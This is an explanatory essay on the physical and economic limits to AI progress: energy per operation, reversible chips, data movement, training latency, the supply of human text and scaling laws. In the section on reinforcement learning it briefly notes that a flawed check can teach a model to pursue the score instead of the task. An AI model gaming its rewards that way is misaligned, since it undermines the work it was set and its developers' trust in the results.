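A tenfold gain in energy efficiency per switch can yield more than a tenfold gain per FLOP, because designers can also reduce the number of switches per FLOP. Frank and Edwards provide good evidence that this matters by comparing two supercomputers that each led the world in their day, ASCI Red in 1997 and Frontier in 2022. Frontier did about 41,600 times as much computation per joule. Better transistors account for a factor of 200 and better architecture for a factor of about 208. Ho and colleagues estimate a ceiling 200 times above the H100, allowing for both kinds of improvement to continue and for much shorter wires than the roadmap expects.

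The online essay *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* also counted energy per switch, but compared it with the bare Landauer limit. It found a factor of 1,175 between the two for the chips of 2020. This factor overstates the headroom for CMOS because it leaves out the extra energy needed for reliability, but it also understates the headroom because it doesn't allow for fewer switches per FLOP. A reader of the essay raised the issue of switches per FLOP using the example of a games console that performs 10¹³ FLOP per second on 200 watts. The reader calculated that the essay's three OOMs could explain the console's gap to the Landauer limit only if each FLOP took about a million erasures, and asked whether it did. A FLOP takes many thousands of erasures in today's chips, but no law of physics requires that many.

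Forethought went to the other extreme and asked how few erasures a FLOP needs in principle. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it discards at least eight bits. Forethought rounded this up to 10. The conversion is then a single division:

- With 10 erasures per FLOP, 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule allow 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.
- With 1,000 erasures per FLOP, they allow 3 × 10¹⁷.

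Today's chips do about 10¹³ FLOP per joule at 8 bits, which leaves 6.5 orders of magnitude of room in the first case and 4.5 in the second. This hundredfold difference doesn't depend on any disagreement about physics. If each erasure must also be reliable and uses 60 times the minimum energy, the limit in the second case drops to about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, close to the ceiling Ho and colleagues give for 4-bit numbers.

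The essay on the next AI winter used its number to predict that chips would reach the limit in 10 to 20 years. That would end "throwing more compute at known algorithms", and progress in AI would slow unless researchers found better ones. But a limit on FLOP per joule restricts total computation only when energy is scarce or expensive, and in 2023 electricity was a small part of the cost of buying and running chips. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and five years of electricity for it at about $3,000. They also calculated that CMOS chips at the ceiling, running for one year on all the energy the world used in 2021, could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP at 16 bits, roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

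### Getting the energy back

Landauer's limit covers only operations that discard information, and a computer can avoid these. Take an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate keeps no record of which. A Toffoli gate has three inputs and keeps enough information to recover them. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and a second pass through the same gate restores the original inputs. Gates like this can perform any calculation. They leave intermediate results behind, but the computer can copy out the answer and then run the steps backwards, which returns the intermediate bits to their starting values without discarding information.

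In CMOS this saves little by itself, since chips lose far more than the Landauer limit at every switch. The larger saving comes from charging the wires gently. Suppose the voltage on a wire rises steadily over a time t instead of jumping. The current is then CV/t, and the heat it produces in a resistance R is

E = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

A voltage ramp ten times as long wastes a tenth as much energy. Engineers call circuits that use such slow ramps *adiabatic*. Their power supply is a resonator, in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum, so the charge that flows out to the logic flows back for the next operation. To draw the charge back gently, the circuit must still hold the information about which wires are charged, which is why adiabatic circuits need reversible logic. The switch holds as much energy as before, so thermal noise is no worse, but the circuit recovers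 most of that energy.

*RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for converting ordinary circuits into reversible adiabatic ones, says that the technique gives up speed to save energy, roughly one for one. Hannah Earley, who co-founded the London company Vaire Computing to build reversible chips, told FirstPrinciples that a chip can use a quarter of the energy at half the clock speed. The two statements agree if Earley meant energy per second, because a chip at half speed does half as many operations per second, each for half the energy. Two such chips together match the speed of the original on half the power.

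That suits AI, where many chips already work side by side. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that cooler chips could sit closer together, so moving data between them would take less time. But running chips more slowly means buying more of them. If an adiabatic chip cost as much as an H100 and used as much electricity at full speed, running two at half speed would save $1,500 of electricity over five years but add $30,000 for the second chip. The trade looks better where power is hard to get at any price, or if chips become much cheaper. An H100's price includes a large markup, and Ho and colleagues remark that the cost of electricity is becoming comparable to the cost of making such chips.

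Reversible circuits are also bigger. *RENESIS* lists the extra lines, the leftover outputs and the work of running steps backwards, and *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) predicts that chip area will grow when designers convert a CMOS function to reversible gates. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* reports a lower top frequency and "slightly more silicon area", though "slightly" is the company's own description.

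Designers also can't slow the circuit down indefinitely, because leakage continues for as long as an operation lasts. Frank and Edwards included leakage in a theoretical comparison based on the industry's roadmap. They found that adiabatic CMOS was up to about 100 times better than the best conventional CMOS, and about 400 times better than conventional CMOS at the same voltage. Those gains are for chips that run on about a hundredth of a watt, and they exclude the overheads of reversible design. A data-centre chip that had to be reasonably fast would gain less.

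Frank has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, when he built test systems with reversible logic at MIT. Frank (2021) gave *Reversible Computing* the subtitle "The Only Future for General Digital Computing". He is now a senior scientist at Vaire, which tested its first chip, Ice River, in August 2025. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, and Frank says it is the first to combine reversible logic with an on-board resonant power supply.

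Vaire measures such chips by a recovery factor, the energy in the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. Ordinary logic has a factor of 1, and a factor of 100 would mean a hundredfold saving. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports factors of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors on Ice River and 1.41 for an adder, which correspond to savings of 44% and 29%. The adder is the better guide because it computes something, and its saving is below the 50% that Vaire expected from simulations, according to Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*. In May 2025 the company had also told Kahn (2025) that initial tests of its components suggested many computations could use half as much electricity.

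Still, a working chip is an advance on simulations. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. The news on Vaire's website up to September 2026 included an award for Earley but no product or second test chip.

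### Which steps are physics?

The numbers above can be compared on one scale if they all refer to 4-bit arithmetic and to Rubin as the present chip. The second and third rows use the midpoints of the CMOS model's ranges, which are 300 switches per FLOP and about 60 times the Landauer limit per switch.

| Ceiling | FLOP per joule | Multiple of Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per FLOP | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2,000,000 |
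| Landauer limit, 300 erasures per FLOP | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 70,000 |
| 300 reliable switches per FLOP | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1,100 |
| With on-chip wires, as in Ho and colleagues | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 280 |
| Rubin | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1 |

Only the energy per erasure, kT ln 2, is an absolute limit. The number of erasures per FLOP depends on the circuit, and the step from 10 to 300 reflects how engineers build multipliers out of ordinary gates. The step to reliable switches depends partly on physics and partly on CMOS. Any switch at room temperature must hold dozens of kT to resist noise, but only irreversible logic must turn that energy into heat every time it switches. The wire term is specific to current CMOS because it depends on the materials around the wires, the distances between transistors and the voltage.

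The factor of 280 at the bottom of the table is possible without a successor to CMOS, but it requires improvements in voltage, wiring and chip design that nobody has yet combined. Every row above it requires dropping at least one of the model's assumptions. Vaire drops the assumption of irreversibility. It made its Ice River chip with a standard 22-nanometre CMOS process, yet the "CMOS limit" doesn't cover the chip, which shows how narrow the paradigm behind such a limit can be. Reversible computing has no row in the table because there is no known physical minimum energy per FLOP for a computer that erases nothing and can run arbitrarily slowly. Its practical ceiling will depend on leakage, resistance and resonator quality, and an adder with a recovery factor of 1.41 is too early a result to estimate that ceiling from.

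## Does moving data set a harder limit than computing?

The CMOS ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated leaves out the energy needed to fetch numbers from separate memory chips. On current hardware, fetching a number can take a hundred times as much energy as calculating with it, so a ceiling based on computing alone may be too high. Dettmers used this difference to argue that AI is near its limits.

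### What it costs to move a bit

A chip sends a bit along a wire by changing the wire's voltage, which takes ½CV² of energy, the same as charging any other part of a circuit. The capacitance C grows with the wire's length, so sending a bit twice as far takes at least twice the energy. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) adds that the energy can rise faster than the distance, because long wires need extra circuits. With today's capacitance and a signal of 0.7 volts, the formula gives about 50 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre.

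Moving data off the processor takes more energy than moving it within the processor. AI chips keep most of their data in stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives rough figures for a stack of the newest generation, HBM4. The stack delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second on 40 watts, or about 3 picojoules per bit (a picojoule is 1,000 femtojoules). A short link between neighbouring chips can use much less energy. William Dally's researcher page at NVIDIA lists a 2024 design that uses 0.19 picojoules per bit.

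| Operation on one 16-bit number | Energy |
|---|---|
| One FLOP on Nvidia's Rubin | 0.5 pJ |
| Moving it 1 mm along an on-chip wire | 0.8 pJ |
| Sending it over a short link to a neighbouring chip | 3 pJ |
| Reading it from HBM4 | 49 pJ |
| Reading it from a standard DDR5 memory module | 470 pJ |

The figure for a FLOP is Rubin's total power divided by its speed, so it overstates the cost of the arithmetic.

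How much data movement matters depends on how often the chip uses each number it fetches. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes n³ multiplications but moves only about 3n² numbers, so the chip uses each number in more calculations when the matrices are large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that an H100 can do 299 multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. The chip needs matrices about 900 numbers wide to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. At that size, moving data to and from HBM4 would add less than 0.1 picojoules to each multiplication.

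Moving data limits a chip most when it writes text for a single user. The model produces one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the *weights* (the model's adjustable numbers) that the token uses. If each 16-bit weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, the energy used to read HBM4 alone limits the chip to about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, about 50 times below Rubin's rating. Companies avoid much of this by answering many users at once, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. Moving data is the harder limit for single-user text, but only on machines that store weights in one place and multiply them in another.

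### Bringing the memory closer

Moving data over distance uses most of the energy, even inside the memory. According to *RPU* (2026), when a chip reads a long stream of data, over 74% of the memory's energy goes to moving bits through the long wires within the stack.

Engineers can shorten the path between memory and processor by stacking them vertically. *DeepStack* (2026) describes accelerators with memory directly on top of the logic. In a simpler version, designers put the processor in the bottom layer of an HBM stack, which Ma and Patterson estimate reduces power two- to threefold at the same bandwidth. Stacks are harder to cool because they have less surface area. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor slowly, which slows the work little when the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory anyway.

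Another option is to put small processors on the memory chips. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt, but programmers then have to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. They consider this division too hard for large models in data centres.

Cerebras, a chip company, makes one processor out of an entire silicon wafer and keeps data in memory spread across it. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) measured the energy of sending data and found that it was up to 74,433 times lower per byte within such a wafer than between H100s. This compares moving data inside one piece of silicon with moving it between two, so it measures the benefit of staying on the wafer more than the quality of either company's wires. The benefit lasts only while the model fits in that memory. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew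 on-chip memory and Cerebras later had to add external memory.

These designs change the resources needed to move data by factors of two to tens of thousands, without new physics. Their limits are capacity, cooling, price and the difficulty of programming.

### Cannell's argument about the brain

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tried to derive a much firmer limit from the energy that wires use. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, chips could keep improving by about six orders of magnitude after matching it. But if the brain is already close to the limit, hardware that matched its efficiency would have little room left to improve, and a sudden leap far beyond human ability would be less likely.

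The argument has five steps:

1. A bit needs an energy of about 0.1 electronvolts to survive thermal noise with heavy error correction, and about 1 electronvolt (roughly 40 kT) to be reliable.
2. A wire is a row of tiles about a nanometre long, which is the wavelength of an electron at that energy.
3. Each tile loses the bit's energy as heat when it passes the bit on.
4. A wire therefore uses about 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Wires on real chips use about that much.
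5. The brain is mostly wiring. At 10 bits per second, its wires would need around 1 watt for reliable signals, and estimates of what they actually use are within about a factor of ten of that.

Cannell concluded that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. He exempted light and superconducting wires from the limit, since they can carry data without losing energy, but dismissed both as impractical inside a chip. Light has a wavelength about 1,000 times that of the electrons, so optical parts are too bulky to replace short wires.

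In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, and more than 100 comments followed. The critics mostly attacked the second and third steps. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but none for moving one. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by forum user DaemonicSigil, gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space. The drive carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever launched it could recover the launch energy when it stopped.

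Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, explained in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* why the tiles don't describe a real wire. When a chip slowly raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. The wire never holds a row of separate bits, so nothing has to copy or erase them one by one.

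Byrnes attributed the loss to a mismatch in voltage. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a receiver could pick out a signal of about 0.7 millivolts from the noise on a wire. Designers use the transistor's voltage for the wires too. Since the energy grows with the square of the voltage, a voltage about 700 times higher than necessary uses about 500,000 times as much energy as necessary, or nearly six orders of magnitude more.

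To recover this energy, a chip would need a tiny voltage converter at every transistor, or a switch that works at around a millivolt. Byrnes listed several candidates, including nanoscale mechanical relays, and thought at least some were sound in principle. Some have worked in laboratories, but Byrnes did not expect chipmakers to adopt them soon. Byrnes also agreed with Cannell that light would not replace most of the wiring inside chips.

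Byrnes regarded the close match between Cannell's formula and real chips as a coincidence. He put ordinary values for capacitance and voltage into the standard formula for a wire and got a similar answer, about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, without using tiles. A match with present chips is weak evidence for a limit in any case, because a formula that described only the energy needed to signal at 500 millivolts would match them too.

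### How the dispute ended

In a comment reproduced in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a forum user called spxtr gave a counterexample based on a real 100-metre coaxial cable. A one-watt signal loses about 0.9 watts as heat along the cable, which spxtr calculated could in theory carry up to 160 billion bits per second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, more than 100 times below the bottom of Cannell's range, without using light or superconductors. The example refutes a limit on all metal wires, but a coaxial cable is far too thick to use inside a chip, so a limit on very small wires could still hold.

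Cannell retreated to roughly that position. In a reply to Byrnes, he called his use of "fundamental" regrettable and said he had meant a trade-off in which larger wires use less energy but take up more room. He still thought it telling that evolution and engineers had arrived at similar wires from very different materials. In the discussion under DaemonicSigil's post, he also agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

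Spxtr, DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Ege Erdil won $150 each, and Cannell paid part of the prize money. Erdil had been the first to suggest the cable example. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, now found the tile model "likely invalid". But he described himself as a layman and awarded the prizes for new and substantive arguments, so the result was not an expert verdict.

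One of Cannell's other points still holds. He estimates that reading a brain's worth of weights from memory 3 centimetres away, 100 times a second, would take 300 kilowatts, or 3 picojoules per bit, the same as the figure for HBM4. The brain avoids this energy use by storing each weight in the synapse that uses it. This is good evidence that keeping memory separate from computation wastes energy, but no evidence that the brain's own wiring is the best possible.

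### The largest training run that fits in three months

Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph worked out how far data movement limits AI training. Developers usually want a training run to finish within a few months, so a larger run needs more GPUs working at once, and each GPU gets a smaller share of every calculation.

Smaller shares make the GPUs less efficient in three ways. First, the matrices on each GPU shrink, so the GPU uses each number it fetches fewer times. Second, the GPUs have to exchange partial results over a network, and this traffic shrinks more slowly than the arithmetic. If developers divide a large layer among four times as many GPUs, each GPU does a quarter of the arithmetic but still handles half as much traffic. Third, every exchange takes a minimum time, its *latency*, however short the message.

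More equipment can make up for a lack of bandwidth, though inefficiently. Latency sets a firmer limit, which follows from a short calculation. A model learns from one batch of tokens at a time and updates its weights before the next, so the batches have to come one after another. The paper assumes a model with 100 blocks, each with two matrix multiplications, and every batch must go through them forwards and then backwards:

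- 400 multiplications in a row at 9 microseconds each take 3.6 milliseconds, which is the minimum time per batch.
- Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such batches.
- At 4 million tokens per batch, the model sees about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
- By a common rule of 20 tokens per weight, that suits a model with about 430 trillion weights, and training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Adding GPUs does not raise this limit, and a run would use its GPUs inefficiently long before reaching it. In the paper's simulation, H100s drop below 80% of the speed that a single GPU can sustain once a run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That was about 100 times the size of the largest run at the time, and runs would reach it in about three years if they kept growing 4.2-fold a year.

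### What the thresholds depend on

The latency limit is proportional to

(b × t / (L × t_L))²

where b is the number of tokens in a batch, t the length of the run, L the number of blocks and t_L the delay per multiplication. Because of the square, small changes matter a lot. A run of six months instead of three could be four times as large.

The batch size is the most uncertain of these. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the weights should change, but past some *critical batch size* the extra accuracy helps little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this size grows roughly with the sixth root of training computation, while researchers at DeepSeek had reported about the cube root. With DeepSeek's figure, the simulated threshold for H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, or by 5.2 OOMs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that optimistic, but a limit that moves so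 far when one exponent changes is mostly a limit of the training method. Using models with fewer, wider layers would also raise the threshold, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much ability such models would lose.

Better hardware moves the threshold less. The simulation tried several improvements to clusters of H100s, which normally have fast links, called NVLink, only within groups of eight:

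| Hardware | Threshold for efficient training |
|---|---|
| Standard H100s | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Either change alone raises the threshold by a factor of 5 to 20, and the two together raise it by a factor of 2,500. The paper concludes with a lower estimate, that better connections would raise it by at most a factor of 100. Faster chips alone do not raise the threshold. The A100's threshold is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly above that of the newer H100, because the H100 improved more in arithmetic than in bandwidth.

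Manufacturers have since moved some way along this table. NVIDIA's *Grace Blackwell GB200* describes a rack in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs instead of eight. Memory has also improved more than talk of a "memory wall" might suggest. Ma and Patterson expect arithmetic to keep outpacing bandwidth, as it did from 2012 to 2022, when the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their bandwidth only 17-fold. But their figures for each generation of HBM imply that bandwidth roughly quadrupled between the H100 and Rubin, as did the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. Arithmetic outpaced bandwidth only for shorter numbers. Rubin does 4-bit arithmetic 35 times as fast as the H100 does 16-bit arithmetic, while its memory can deliver about 16 times as many numbers.

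Optical links would improve bandwidth more than delay. An optical link uses most of its energy converting electrical signals to light and back at its ends, so the total barely rises with distance. A link that used 1 picojoule per bit would use less energy than a wire that used 50 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at distances over 2 centimetres. In *co-packaged optics*, manufacturers put the converter in the same package as the chip, which shortens the copper part of the route. At best this would bring a cluster close to the third row of the table, because light in glass is no faster than a signal in a good cable.

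### Light, heat and distance

The speed of light sets an absolute minimum on delay, but today's delays are far above it. Light travels 1.8 kilometres through optical fibre in 9 microseconds, and GPUs that share a layer are usually much closer together than that. Most of the delay comes from chips, switches and software. If engineers cut the 9-microsecond delay tenfold, light could travel 180 metres in the time left, and distance would begin to matter within a large building.

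Distance becomes a problem at a smaller scale when developers spread a run over several sites. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through fibre to a site 1,000 kilometres away and back. With batches of 4 million tokens, a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP has about 120 milliseconds for each batch, which is enough time for one such exchange if the link has enough bandwidth. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP has only 17 milliseconds per batch, and the exchange would take up more than half of that. This is a problem only for *synchronous* training, in which all the sites update to the same new weights after every batch. If each site trained separately for many batches before combining its results with the others', the delay would hardly matter, though whether the model would learn as well depends on the algorithm.

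Heat is the other absolute constraint. A machine has to release its heat through its surface, which shrinks as the machine gets smaller. Cannell calculated that a brain ten times smaller in each direction, with the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it could only radiate its heat away. Pumped coolant removes far more heat, so the amount of computing that fits in a given space depends on the cooling system as well as on physics.

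Power and money are likely to run out before any of these limits stops a training run. At Rubin's 16-bit efficiency, a three-month run of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would draw about 1.3 terawatts, more than 40 times the power capacity of all AI data centres at the end of 2025. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that even a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024. At the same prices, a run at their efficiency threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would have cost about $20 billion.

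## Is running out of human text a limit on AI?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the largest training run network latency allows would use about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. The public web holds less than a twentieth of that in usable text, so developers who kept training models as they do now would run out of human writing long before they reached the latency limit.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known forecast of when AI developers will run out of public human text. The 2024 revision estimates that if training sets keep growing at the usual rate, developers will be using roughly all of this text at some point between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. People often call this point the "data wall".

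### How the forecast works

Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then judged that, because much of the web is junk, developers could use only 10% to 40% of it without making their models noticeably worse. But a model also learns from reading the same text again, and they treated this as multiplying the stock by up to five. These two adjustments gave about 400 trillion tokens, though people often quote the forecast with a figure of 300 trillion.

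The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow fortyfold in a little over four years, matching the stock of human text in 2028. That date depends little on the size of the stock, since doubling the stock would delay it by less than ten months.

The period covered by the forecast has begun, but outsiders can't easily check the prediction because the leading labs don't publish the sizes of their training sets. They can make a rough estimate from the computation used in training. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained most of its 2026 releases with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so at the usual 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 18 trillion tokens, far less than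 the stock. But developers often train a smaller model on much more text because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models get up to 100 times the usual ratio. At 100 times the usual ratio, the same run uses 180 trillion tokens, nearly half the stock. These estimates neither confirm nor refute the forecast, since training sets could reach the limit very soon or several years from now.

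Even if the projection is right, it applies only to models trained on text that people have published, repeated a handful of times, and only if they learn no more from each token than today's models do. Villalobos and colleagues did not claim more than that. They estimated that the web's images are equivalent to another 300 trillion tokens and its videos to 1,350 trillion, and they thought that other kinds of data, text written by models and more efficient learning might all support further progress.

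### Getting more from the same text

Experiments on efficient learning usually measure *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability p to "chocolate" coming next. The loss on that word is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over every token in a test text.

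Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They used only 200 million tokens so that they could use far more computation per token than developers normally do. Simply repeating the text soon failed, because after too many passes a model with 300 million weights began to *overfit*, meaning it memorised its training text and got worse at predicting anything else. Larger models did not solve this, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

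Kim and colleagues first increased *weight decay*, a standard technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and so discourages memorising. The largest models needed over 30 times the usual amount. With that change, bigger models were consistently better, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. The researchers then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. This lowered the limit to 3.34, and to 3.27 once they had retuned the individual models. The ordinary method would have needed 5.17 times as much text to do as well as this approach did when both the size and the number of models grew.

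These methods take a great deal of computation, although a single small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. A bigger doubt is whether the savings will persist at larger scales. The main experiment used 50,000 times less text than the largest training sets of 2024, so the prediction that they will is an extrapolation. If they do, a factor of 5.17 would delay the data wall by slightly less than two years at the old rate of growth.

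### Text written by models

Developers can also have models write training text, called *synthetic data*, such as explanations, worked solutions or new versions of existing web pages. Patel and Han say the labs are obviously using it widely, but there is much less public evidence on how well it works. In one encouraging result, Kim and colleagues trained a new model to imitate an old one of exactly the same design, and the new one had a lower loss, even though the old one was trained only on the same 200 million tokens.

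Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and public training sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, while better model designs and training methods reduced it only 3.7-fold. They warn that the main driver of progress in pretraining will stall if developers cannot extend their data with synthetic text, though they say they have no particular reason to expect this and did not test it. Their runs were also tiny, at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large models.

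Synthetic text contains the mistakes of the model that wrote it, and it adds no facts about the world unless the model had an outside source, such as a search engine or a laboratory result. If each generation of models learns mainly from the writing of the last, rare facts and unusual phrasing tend to disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Developers can reduce the problem by mixing in human text, or by discarding bad samples if they have a way to identify them.

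### Practice on problems with checkable answers

A computer can check the answers to some tasks. In *reinforcement learning* on these tasks, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt by running the code or comparing the final number with the correct answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model doesn't need human-written solutions to copy, so the supply of human text matters much less.

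Anthropic's models provide some evidence that this works. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a pretraining loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own scale. But their scores on the company's capability index, which combines many tests into one number, rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's figures. The improvement must have come from something other than predicting text better. Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause, though it isn't clear from the scores how much of the improvement came from tasks with checkable answers.

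The method's main limitation is its dependence on those tasks. A program can check a proof or a piece of code much more easily than a business plan, and practice on proofs and code may not improve a model's business plans. A pass or fail also gives the model at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, whereas pretraining corrects it on every token. A model learns almost nothing from a problem it never solves, so reinforcement learning still depends on a good start from pretraining. Badly written checks are another problem because they reward the wrong behavior. According to 机器之心's report, Anthropic runs thousands of these training environments, and a flaw in even one can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task.

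### How many words a person needs

A person who heard or read 150 words a minute during every waking hour would take in about a billion words by the age of 20. Nobody does that, so a billion is a generous upper limit. A training set of 10 trillion tokens contains about 8 trillion words, about 8,000 times as many.

The online essay *But won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?* treats this kind of gap as proof that minds can be much more data-efficient than today's AI. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow the labs only until they invented better methods. The first claim is right, at least if "data" means words, because people learn to reason and converse from far fewer words than any model has needed. No law of nature, then, requires trillions of words.

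The comparison can't show how much a program that learns only from text could gain. People also see, touch, try things out and get corrected, and evolution shaped their brains before they heard a word. They also learn much less than a language model in some respects, since no person knows the contents of a large part of the web. The second claim is even weaker, because "only until they invented better methods" could mean two years or fifty, and the existence of human brains doesn't indicate which.

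### The part of the loss that never goes away

Researchers describe how loss depends on size and data with a *scaling law*, a formula they fit to the results of many training runs. A common one is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on unseen text, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trained on. A, B, α and β are positive constants that the researchers fit to their training runs. The term with N is the loss due to the model's finite size, and the term with D is the loss due to finite data. Both terms shrink slowly towards zero as N and D grow. With α at 0.34, the value from the Chinchilla study that Kim and colleagues cite, halving the model-size term takes nearly eight times as many weights.

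E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Researchers call it the *irreducible* loss. There must be some minimum loss, because even a perfect reader can't be sure which word a writer will choose next. For a given body of text and a given amount of preceding context, that minimum would be an absolute limit. But nobody can measure it directly, and the E in a scaling law is only an estimate of it.

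The estimate depends on the text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Computer code has a lower floor than a novel because it is full of brackets and repeated names that are easy to guess. To see the tokenizer's effect, suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 1,000. If the tokenizer cuts the passage into 500 tokens, the average loss per token is 2.0. If it cuts the same passage into 400 longer tokens, the average is 2.5, though the model has predicted the passage equally well.

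The estimate of E also depends on the formula. Nobody has trained an infinite model, so E comes from extending a curve far beyond the data, and another curve that fits the same runs may level off at a different value. Kim and colleagues estimated floors for a fixed 200 million tokens, which correspond to E plus the data term in the formula above. Changing the training method lowered the floor from 3.43 to 3.27 on the same text, while repeating the runs with different random starting points moved the estimates by up to 0.02.

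Even if a model's loss were close to E, that would not limit what the model could do, because loss is an average over all tokens, and few tokens depend on hard thinking. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a difficult problem, a model's probability of getting it right can rise from 1% to 99% while its average loss falls by less than 0.0005, which is about one-fortieth of the random variation in Kim and colleagues' estimates.

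Predicting human text well can require abilities that humans lack. For example, a person can easily make a table of large numbers and their prime factors by multiplying primes together. A model that reads each number first has to predict its factors, which is much harder.

### Two published loss curves

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess whether pretraining at the leading labs had stalled, because the labs kept their losses secret. OpenAI published its losses on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most of what AI can do comes from training a good predictor of text, and that labs should therefore compare their losses and base shared safety standards on them.

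OpenAI measured the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. It was 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.732 for OpenAI's best unreleased model, which means the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 40% to 48%.

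Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that before the drop, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Anyone who saw the chart at the end of 2025 might reasonably have concluded that pretraining had reached its ceiling. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the flat stretch reflected one company's troubles, and the steep drop may not last either.

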